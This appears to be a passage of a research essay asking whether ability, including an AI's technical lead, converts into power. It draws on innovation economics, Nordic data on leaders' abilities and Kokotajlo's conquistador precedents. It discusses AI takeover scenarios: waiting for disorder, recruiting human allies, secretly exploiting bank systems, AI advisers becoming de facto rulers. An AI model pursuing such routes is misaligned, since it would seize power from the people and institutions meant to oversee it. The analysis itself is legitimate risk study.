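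Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which combines many X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI sold records and electronics and had little experience serving hospitals. Its scanner was much more complicated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and repairs. EMI was not equipped to provide these and was slow to see that they were important.

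EMI launched the scanner in the United States in 1973. Competitors could take one apart and copy its essential features, and courts upheld some of EMI's patent claims only later. General Electric and Technicare already had sales staff, service engineers and good reputations among hospitals, and General Electric began taking orders in 1976. The next year the American government began requiring hospitals to get approval for expensive equipment, which severely shrank the market. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and EMI's scanner losses forced it to sell itself to Thorn, another British company. EMI left the scanner business within eight years of the American launch, and although it went on receiving royalties, other firms made most of the money.

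The scanner shows that excellent engineering does not make up for a missing service department, at least when competitors are good engineers too. General Electric could build a comparable machine within about three years. If that had taken twenty years, EMI would have had time to hire technicians and learn how hospitals buy equipment. This is consistent with Teece's theory, in which an innovator whose technology nobody can copy is almost sure to profit for some time and can use that time to build or buy whatever else it needs. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about an AI so far ahead that no one could reproduce its work.

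### Firms that kept their lead

Teece chose his cases to explain a puzzle, so we cannot use them to estimate how often pioneers lose. His later article, *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018), mentions pioneers that did well. Genentech was among the first companies to develop drugs with biotechnology and was still the second-largest biotechnology firm 30 years later. Intel invented the microprocessor and kept a leading position for more than three decades, though Nvidia has since far surpassed it.

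Digital platforms are even stronger counterexamples. A platform that attracts many users also attracts people who make products for it, and their products bring in more users. A competitor who copies the software still lacks the users and the product makers. David Autor and colleagues use "superstar firms" to mean highly productive companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales. They found that sales in most American industries became more concentrated between the early 1980s and the early 2010s. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before most of today's largest technology companies became dominant.

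These companies also relied on assets other than technology. Google had better search technology than its early rivals, and it used the money it earned to buy the kind of complementary asset that EMI lacked. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. Using the earnings from a technical lead to buy such assets is the most plausible way to make the advantage last, and a takeover argument requires only one firm or system to succeed at it. An average across all innovators is weak evidence about such exceptional cases.

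### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In a 2018 article, Teece describes AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and helps people in other fields innovate. He argues that pioneers of such technologies usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value, because most of the benefits appear in other companies' products. The transformer fits this pattern so far. Google's researchers published the design in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a mass-market chatbot.

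Copying is quick in AI. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as wide as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025, and puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI safety institute put that lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

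Test scores may make the followers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, particularly for people who keep meeting new problems in their work. But the followers are good enough to threaten the leaders' sales. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

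The price of using AI models has fallen steeply by some measures and hardly at all by others. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

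Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in prices between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per token of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimated a fall of about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%, all of it from better models going on sale. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all, possibly because newer models use more tokens per task. Customers seem to have been getting more ability for similar money, and they still pay well for the best model available.

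A developer that stopped improving would therefore lose its advantage much faster than Nordhaus's 20% a year. But in his formula, profits can be high despite rapid decay if innovation is also rapid. With α at 7% and λ at 20%, raising productivity growth from 1% to 10% raises the margin from 0.4% to 7%. At 19% growth, the price would be more than double the cost. Nordhaus designed the formula for small improvements, so the last figure is only an illustration, but comparing the speed of innovation with the speed of copying is the right approach for AI. A company whose AI accelerates its own research could stay ahead even if competitors copied every model within months.

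Teece's theory fits Anthropic best on complementary assets. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026) and spent nearly $10 billion, or almost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue, on computing and infrastructure (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). It has promised to buy $518 billion of computing and largely cannot cancel (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026). Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), all of which compete with Anthropic for users. EMI had no service engineers, and Anthropic similarly depends on other companies for much of its computing and distribution.

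Even so, Anthropic has done far better than EMI did. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 13 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable. Its operating margin, excluding pay in shares and some charitable gifts, rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

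OpenAI's position is weaker. It cut prices aggressively to win back customers, and its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but it is still far from profitable, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its annualised revenue was flat at about $50 billion in the two months to the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

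Investors expect the leading AI companies to keep much of the value of what they invent. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the most of any company in history. Buyers briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion that day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

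Valuations like these are consistent with Nordhaus's low average. If Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, and its $2 trillion valuation came entirely from exceptional profits, the present value of its innovations to the world would be about $90 trillion, which is less than the world economy produces in a year. An innovator could therefore pass on almost all the benefits of a technology this important and still become one of the richest organisations in history.

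But a valuation is a forecast, and investors have made similar forecasts before. Between 1995 and 2000 the value of American computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that their innovations could justify such a rise only if the companies kept at least half of the value they created for society. If they kept 7%, the justified rise was about $410 billion. Most investors in those companies did badly in the crash that followed, so Nordhaus's scepticism was sound for the group as a whole. But it was badly wrong for the firms that later mattered most, such as Amazon, which survived the crash and became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

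### Power that income does not measure

Wealth is only one route to political power, and companies that spend it on lobbying and elections do not always get what they want. Income can also be a poor guide to who controls a company. Anthropic's investors supplied $81.3 billion in November, but a special class of shares leaves most of the power over the company with its seven cofounders. Their control comes from a legal arrangement that courts will enforce, and an AI with the same technical knowledge would not have that control.

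Nordhaus's measure would also become misleading if automated firms displaced human ones. It excludes the normal return on investment, which today goes to many people. Whoever controlled the automated firms would receive that return too, and could own nearly everything without earning above-normal profits.

A larger gap in this evidence is that it concerns innovations that firms sold or used in ordinary business. Innovators keep so little because competing for customers pushes down prices and gives others something to copy. This doesn't happen if nobody sells the ability. A developer could keep its best model for its own use, and an AI that found a way into a bank's computers could use the method without selling it. Others might find the same flaw within a few months, too soon for the AI to build a lasting monopoly, but it could empty the accounts in that time.

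When developers sell their models, the buyers include the banks, governments and security companies that would have to resist an attack. In that case, it is reassuring that innovators keep only a small share of the gains, because everyone else gets a large share. It is less reassuring if developers keep their strongest systems to themselves, and profit figures don't cover models that are not for sale.

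## How able the people who hold office and run companies are

Most people with power over an institution get it from their job, for example as a mayor, member of parliament or chief executive. If ability brings power, the people in these jobs should be more able than other people. Sweden has unusually good records for checking this, because its armed forces used to test nearly every young man and researchers can link the results to later careers.

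The tests took two days, usually at age 18. A written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension gave each man a cognitive score from 1 to 9. The average was about 5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 2, so one point equals roughly 7.5 IQ points. The top 4% of men got a 9. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential from 1 to 9 based on social maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability. The interviewers knew the cognitive scores, so the two measures are not fully independent, but the correlation between them is only 0.34.

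### Politicians, company heads and professionals

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked these scores to records of more than 200,000 people who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. About 50,000 of them won a seat. Scores are available for men born between 1951 and 1980, and the averages in 2011 were:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
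|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Political scientists at universities | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
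| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

On one reading, ability helps at every stage of a political career. Candidates score above the average man, councillors above unsuccessful candidates, and mayors and members of parliament higher still. Family background explains little of this, because politicians are also abler than their own brothers. The gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, and the gap in leadership scores was 78% as large. Parties also put abler candidates higher on their lists, especially where elections were close. There are no test scores for women, but the earnings of women in politics, adjusted for age, education, type of work and place, suggest that they are at least as strongly selected as men.

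The results can also be read as evidence that the ablest groups are not the most powerful. Doctors score a full point higher than members of parliament, and roughly a quarter of all Swedish men score higher than the average member. Within politics, mayors score slightly lower than ordinary members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly regard mayors as more influential because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

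In business, the gap in cognitive ability between company heads and the ablest professions depends on company size, and it almost disappears at large companies. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom headed a company between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 148 ran a company with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The average cognitive score of those 148 was 7.2, compared with 7.5 for doctors, 7.1 for engineers and 6.7 for lawyers.

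The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, the top 8% for non-cognitive ability and the top 26% for height. He was in the top 5% for the three traits combined. Non-cognitive ability here is a psychologist's rating, similar to the leadership score but available for nearly all conscripts. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear necessary but not sufficient for heading a large company.

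These averages start from a job and give the ability of the people in it. The takeover argument goes in the other direction, from ability to power. The study's figures also allow a rough calculation, not made by its authors, of how many men with each score headed a large company:

| Score | Chance, by cognitive score | Chance, by non-cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
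| 5 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 7 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 9 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 700 |

A man with the top cognitive score was about 12 times as likely to run a large company as a man with an average score, but the odds against him were still about 2,100 to 1. This is in large part because there are so few such jobs, and also because boards didn't choose only by the three traits. If they had, all 148 men would have come from about the top 0.01% of the population, but half of them were outside the top 5%.

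### Why the ablest groups do not have the most power

One possible reason is that able people prefer other careers. Doctors have about the same leadership scores as mayors and much higher cognitive scores, so their scores don't explain why more of them don't hold office. Most of them probably never ran. This weakens Barak and Edelman's use of these scores as evidence that ability adds little to leadership, because doctors who never ran don't show whether ability helps candidates win.

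Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians were abler than average and had earned more than average before taking office, although economists had predicted that able people would avoid politics because they could earn more elsewhere. Pay relative to other jobs still seems to matter. Top politicians were abler in municipalities that paid their mayors well, and politics drew fewer of the ablest people from occupations in which pay rises steeply with age.

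Comparing people who all chose politics removes part of this problem. Councillors outscored unsuccessful candidates by 0.4 points in cognitive ability and 0.3 in leadership. Mayors outscored councillors by 0.3 points in cognitive ability and 0.6 in leadership. So ability helps people who want office, but the differences are modest, and the leadership score seems to matter more later in a career.

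Career choice explains less in business. Adams and colleagues looked up the occupations of about 54,000 men whose combined traits were better than those of the median large-company head. Only 4.6% worked in medicine and 6.5% in teaching, including academia. About 18,000 of the men, a third, were in corporate management, and 3,610 of these ran smaller companies. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these managers didn't want a bigger job, though some surely didn't. A quarter of the 54,000 worked in jobs that Sweden's statistical agency classes as low- or medium-skilled.

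Another explanation is that voters and boards select for other traits. This fits the scores of the university economists, who are well above mayors in cognitive ability and well below them in leadership. It also fits a model that predicts who heads a company of any size, in which non-cognitive ability gets 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Each extra centimetre of height counts about as much as 0.9 IQ points. For Swedish company heads, at least, cognitive ability matters more than twice as much as height, whereas Patel guessed that extreme power correlates even less with abstract ability than with height.

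Finnish voters choose individual candidates, while Swedish parties largely decide who gets their seats. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, by Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, used tests that cover about 80% of Finnish men. As in Sweden, candidates were abler than the population, and elected politicians were abler still. Members of parliament scored slightly higher in cognitive ability than men with degrees or highly skilled jobs, and considerably higher in non-cognitive traits. The wish to lead and dutifulness, which includes honesty, best predicted who became a candidate. The Swedish pattern is therefore unlikely to be just a product of party lists. But both countries are stable, wealthy democracies, and the results may not apply to dictatorships or to countries where politicians buy votes.

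Together, these traits leave most of the differences in success unexplained. Among Swedish company heads, a model with the three traits and a few controls accounts for about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% of the variation in pay. Heads of large companies earn about 12 times as much as the general population, and their traits explain only about a tenth of that premium. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, early connections and luck may account for some of the rest. People can also gain authority directly through their families. Men who ran companies their families had founded averaged 5.7 in cognitive ability, lower than hired managers.

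A third explanation is that ability has diminishing returns, but the evidence is mixed. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found that the link between cognitive ability and pay fades among Sweden's highest earners, according to PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall*. Terviö's *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, which uses Finnish data, suggests instead that average ability rises ever more steeply towards the top of the earnings scale. Both studies measure pay, which is an imperfect guide to power. In the table above, the gains from cognitive ability shrink at high scores but don't stop. Men with a non-cognitive score of 9 are more than eight times as likely to run a large company as men with a score of 7. Each of the top scores has only 25 to 45 company heads, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

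### Whether very high intelligence hurts leaders

Beyond some point, more intelligence might make someone a worse leader. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) covered 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, with IQ scores for 171 of them. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how each manager led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

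The researchers had predicted a peak at 124 from Simonton's 1985 theory of how many people would accept someone as a leader. If people followed anyone cleverer than themselves, extra intelligence would always help, but by less and less. Going from an IQ of 100 to 116 puts you ahead of another 34% of the population, while going from 116 to 132 adds only 14%. Simonton also assumed that people can't follow the reasoning of someone more than 16 points above them. The share of the population within 16 points below the leader is then largest, at 38%, when the leader has an IQ of 108.

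Finally, the theory subtracts everyone cleverer than the leader, because they are likely to criticise the leader's ideas. This raises the best IQ for a leader to 119. At 148, almost nobody is cleverer than the leader, but only about 2% of the population are close enough to understand them. The best IQ is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, so a physicist whom a sales team can't understand might lead a laboratory very well.

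The evidence that high intelligence hurts managers is weak. If the managers' scores are normally distributed, only about ten of the 171 had an IQ above 130. The sample also included only people who had become managers, which creates a selection effect. Companies may have promoted some very clever people for their technical work despite poor leadership, while less clever managers probably needed to be good with people to be promoted at all. Intelligence could then look harmful among managers even if it helps people in general. In Sweden, company heads' pay kept rising roughly in line with cognitive ability, even when Adams and colleagues divided the men with the top score into four groups.

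Ratings also measure people's opinions of a leader rather than the leader's achievements. Antonakis and colleagues expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work depends less on personal relationships. They also cite research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. Intelligence may therefore help people govern more than it helps them get elected. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, since historians may think a president was clever because he succeeded.

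Simonton's theory is a better guide to how clever people behave at work than to the limits of what an AI could do. Taken literally, it implies that a superintelligent AI would have no followers, because nobody could understand it. That conclusion depends on leaders being unable to simplify what they say without seeming condescending or unsophisticated. Language models already explain the same idea differently to a child and to a specialist, and people follow a doctor's advice without understanding the biochemistry.

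### Technical skill and superhuman ability

General cognitive ability is not the same as technical superiority. The closest the Swedish records come to technical skill is one part of the written test, which measured technical comprehension. Adams and colleagues report the parts separately:

| Test | All men | Engineers | Heads of large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical comprehension | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
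| Spatial ability | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Verbal comprehension | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Inductive reasoning | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Non-cognitive ability | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Engineers do better than heads of large companies on the technical and spatial tests, and worse on everything else. The largest gap by far is in non-cognitive ability. Technical comprehension also differs less between the heads of small and large companies than reasoning or verbal ability does. The Finnish study found a similar pattern in politics, where men with better spatial reasoning were slightly less likely to become candidates or win seats than men with equal scores on the other tests. But Jokela and colleagues found that arithmetic reasoning helped at both stages.

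This is the best evidence in these records that narrow technical ability is a weaker route to authority than broad ability, but it is indirect. A test of technical comprehension at 18 measures aptitude, and a man who did well on it might never have built anything. The records don't identify people who were far ahead of everyone else in a technical field, and there would be too few of them to study this way.

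The men in these records could legally run for parliament or head a company, so their scores can't measure how much ability would help an AI, which has no such right.

The scores also don't extend beyond the human range. An AI that answered every question on the cognitive test correctly would get a 9, the same score as 4% of Swedish men.

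## Small forces that conquered empires

Voters, parties or boards chose the men in the Swedish and Finnish records for their jobs. An AI takeover would be more like conquest, in which people lose power to someone they never chose. In the early sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, and Portuguese forces of about a thousand men seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treats these campaigns as evidence that an AI with a modest lead could take over much of the world.

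### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way there, Cortés fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, whose small state the empire surrounded. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan, where they took him hostage and tried to rule through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army.

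By the time Cortés returned, Tenochtitlan was turning against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled the city, losing hundreds of men and perhaps 4,000 Tlaxcalan allies. They recovered in Tlaxcala and gathered more allies while smallpox spread through the region. In May 1521 the Spaniards began their final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 of their own men, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city fell in August.

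Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca. The Spaniards ambushed his escort, killed thousands of people and captured him. He paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and they executed him the next year. Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war, in which rivals murdered Pizarro. They did not complete the conquest until 1572.

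In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, lost it within months and then retook it. He captured Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511 and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Some of his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

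### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks the conquests refute the common assumption that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, is only somewhat better at technology, strategy and diplomacy, knows very little about the place it is invading, and is internally divided. He concludes that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think, but not that it is likely.

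A few months later, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, a claimant wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle, and so never has to face all its opponents at once. People join partly because they expect others to join, like the officials deciding whether to obey a newcomer at their ministry. In the AI version, a faction of people with AI advisers might defeat one without them, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

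A reader of the talk compared this process to an epidemic. If each victory adds more strength than it uses up, the conqueror's final size depends mostly on how much there is to conquer, and a small difference in the initial advantage can decide whether the invaders build an empire or are massacred. But another reader pointed out that large premodern empires rarely had more than about 60 million people. The Mongols reached roughly 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. Kokotajlo agrees that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because distance and language slow communication. An AI might have less trouble with this, since it could put a copy of itself in every province.

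### Disease

Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, leaving an inexperienced ruler to organise the defence. Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption" after readers objected that he had underrated disease. He dropped this limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman also doubts that disease was decisive. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he notes that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, although Cortés could then replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out for about three months under siege. In Peru an epidemic killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war, but smallpox had probably not yet reached the Incas. Hoffman adds that the conquest itself caused much of the later population decline, because war and forced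 labour kept people from feeding their families and having children.

Most of that fall in population came after the empires had collapsed, so it cannot explain why they collapsed. Even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90% beforehand, the invaders would still have been vastly outnumbered. But a state that loses its ruler and half its commanders to an epidemic in a few weeks may be unable to use the soldiers it still has. Disease therefore probably mattered a good deal in Mexico and less directly in Peru. It gave Albuquerque no advantage, since people in Asia had the same immunity as Europeans, but he also conquered much less.

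If small forces can win only in times of disorder, that is a weak safeguard against AI, because wars, coups and epidemics are common enough that an AI could wait for one.

### Allies and captured rulers

It is misleading to say that 500 Spaniards conquered Mexico. Both Spanish armies grew enormously by recruiting local people:

| Event | Europeans | Local allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés lands, April 1519 | About 500 | None | |
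| Assault on Tenochtitlan, May 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | City falls in August |
| Cajamarca, November 1532 | 168 | None | Atahualpa captured |
| Advance on Cuzco, November 1533 | 250–300 | About 40,000 | City falls |
| Attack on Manco Inca at Ollantaytambo, January 1537 | About 100 | About 30,000 | Spanish defeat |

Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. By Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting without allies would each have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match an army of 80,000. A Publishers Weekly review of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs long before Cortés arrived and had their own reasons for wanting Tenochtitlan destroyed.

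This objection corrects the popular story but barely weakens Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on small groups being able to recruit large ones. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge rather than the Tlaxcalans, who supplied far more of the soldiers. Kokotajlo partly credits cunning but thinks other causes mattered more. One plausible cause is that the local states distrusted each other, and each found it easier to follow a foreigner than a neighbour. More Spaniards also kept arriving by sea, while the local population was shrinking.

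The Spaniards defeated Mexico's rulers within two years, but they took much longer to govern the country and relied on its existing administration to do so. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that they didn't at first speak the local languages, so they left most local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They treated Tlaxcala better than other states.

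Another objection is that Cortés and Pizarro were lucky to capture an emperor. Pizarro was lucky that Atahualpa entered Cajamarca with an escort unready for a fight. But seizing the ruler was a deliberate tactic, and Pizarro knew that it had worked in Mexico. It gained the Spaniards time and treasure but not lasting obedience, since Tenochtitlan rose against them while they still held Moctezuma. Whether the tactic works also depends on how the state is organised. If someone kidnapped the American president, the vice-president could take over, and the armed forces would have no reason to obey the kidnapper.

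Historians and Kokotajlo's readers disagree about why the emperors fell for it. Kokotajlo suspects the Spaniards had more experience, because they had been invading unfamiliar societies for decades. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, argued that written accounts of earlier wars had taught Europeans tricks that the Incas could not have known. But another of Kokotajlo's readers replied that Pizarro was illiterate and that the Incas understood deception. Restall rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost because they were naive. According to the Native American news outlet ICT, he says they had a written language and skilled diplomats, and that disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel defeated them.

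### What the weapons did

Restall argues that guns did little to help the conquistadors, in a passage from his book quoted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). The Spaniards had few cannons and no roads on which to move them. Damp air ruined their gunpowder, and a soldier with a firearm was lucky to get off one shot before he had to use the gun as a club. The steel sword was far more useful. It was longer and less brittle than the Aztecs' obsidian weapons, and longer and sharper than Andean clubs and axes. A Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many opponents while suffering only bruises and light wounds.

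The battle of Otumba, a week after the flight from Tenochtitlan, supports this view. With no cannons and only seven firearms, about 600 Spaniards and 800 Tlaxcalans defeated an army of at least 10,000. But they also had 13 horsemen, and the death of the Aztec commander seems to have broken his army. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees with Restall about swords but finds his argument weaker when he disputes the general superiority of Spanish weapons.

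Armour gave less protection than people often suppose. Kokotajlo notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that Cortés's men were almost wiped out several times.

Hoffman makes a stronger case for technology, pointing out that 190 Spaniards in Cuzco survived a siege by more than 100,000 Incas. Even with local auxiliaries, this was a remarkable defence. However, he defines technology as everything that makes victory more likely, including training, supply, discipline and administration. That definition is sensible for explaining why Europe won, though it is less helpful for judging an AI that is good at designing weapons without an army of its own, because most of what an army does then counts as technology.

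The weapons mainly kept small groups of Spaniards alive. As Restall puts it, steel let them "hold out long enough for native allies to save them". He thinks that if disease, local disunity or steel had been missing, expeditions such as those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed. Cajamarca is the best evidence of what weapons could do alone, since Pizarro had no allies there. But even that victory needed surprise, and he had tens of thousands of allies when he reached Cuzco.

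Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that the warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. If Kokotajlo is right, the equipment was not enough by itself to make the conquest possible.

### Portuguese power in Asia

Albuquerque's case is important to Kokotajlo because Albuquerque had no help from plague or civil war. It is also the case that historians' work weakens most. The Portuguese in India used to say that Asia was not like America, because their Asian enemies had firearms and steel swords. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) add that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire as Pizarro destroyed the Incas'. Both sides used artillery at Goa in 1510. Three years later, Albuquerque told his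 king that Goa was making better guns than Germany.

The Portuguese did have a clear technical lead at sea. Their ships carried heavy guns that could hole an enemy at the waterline, had hulls strong enough to withstand their opponents' smaller guns, and could sail closer to the wind. In 1502 a Portuguese squadron of 18 ships met about 90 Indian ships off the Malabar coast. It sank several, badly damaged others and came through almost unharmed. Despite this lead, the Portuguese lost to a fleet from Egypt and western India at Chaul in 1508. They beat the Egyptians at Diu the following year, after the Egyptians' local allies had abandoned them.

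The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Gunboat Diplomacy* that Europeans won control of the Asian seas largely by default. China had sent fleets with up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, so Asian states were capable of naval expansion, but most of their rulers didn't want it. One ruler of Gujarat, in western India, said that wars at sea were merchants' affairs and did not concern the prestige of kings.

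Portugal ran a protection racket at sea, requiring merchant ships to buy passes and attacking those without them. The king never had enough ships to enforce the system fully, but in 1518 he earned more from spices than from the whole of Portugal. The Portuguese lost much of their advantage near the shore and in rivers, where they regularly suffered defeats. A ruler in Sri Lanka decreed that the Christians would rule the sea while he ruled the land.

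Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that Europeans in Asia and Africa before the Industrial Revolution survived mostly by deferring to stronger local powers. A passage from the book, quoted in the New York Journal of Books, explains that they accepted the authority of the great Asian empires because they knew they could not defeat them. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, likewise explains European expansion by local allies and, above all, by deference. If this is right, Albuquerque took valuable positions that the empires had not thought worth a serious fight, but he did not conquer an empire. An AI could gain a lot in the same way, for example by controlling a market or a computer network that governments had neglected, but this would not show that it could defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

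Sharman's account works less well for India in the later eighteenth century. In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the English East India Company, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of around 50,000. Clive had secretly won over an enemy commander, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. The company soon gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India, which helped pay for further conquests. Plassey is a better precedent for Kokotajlo's argument than Albuquerque's campaigns, because a trading company with a small army gained control of a rich state with little help from disease, and its bargain with Mir Jafar was the decisive step.

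### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases unfairly. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and a quick search led him to Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. He also denied that the conquistadors had many failures for every success. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. But Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. He mentions early attempts to conquer Yucatan, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca in southern Mexico, and a journey into the Amazon.

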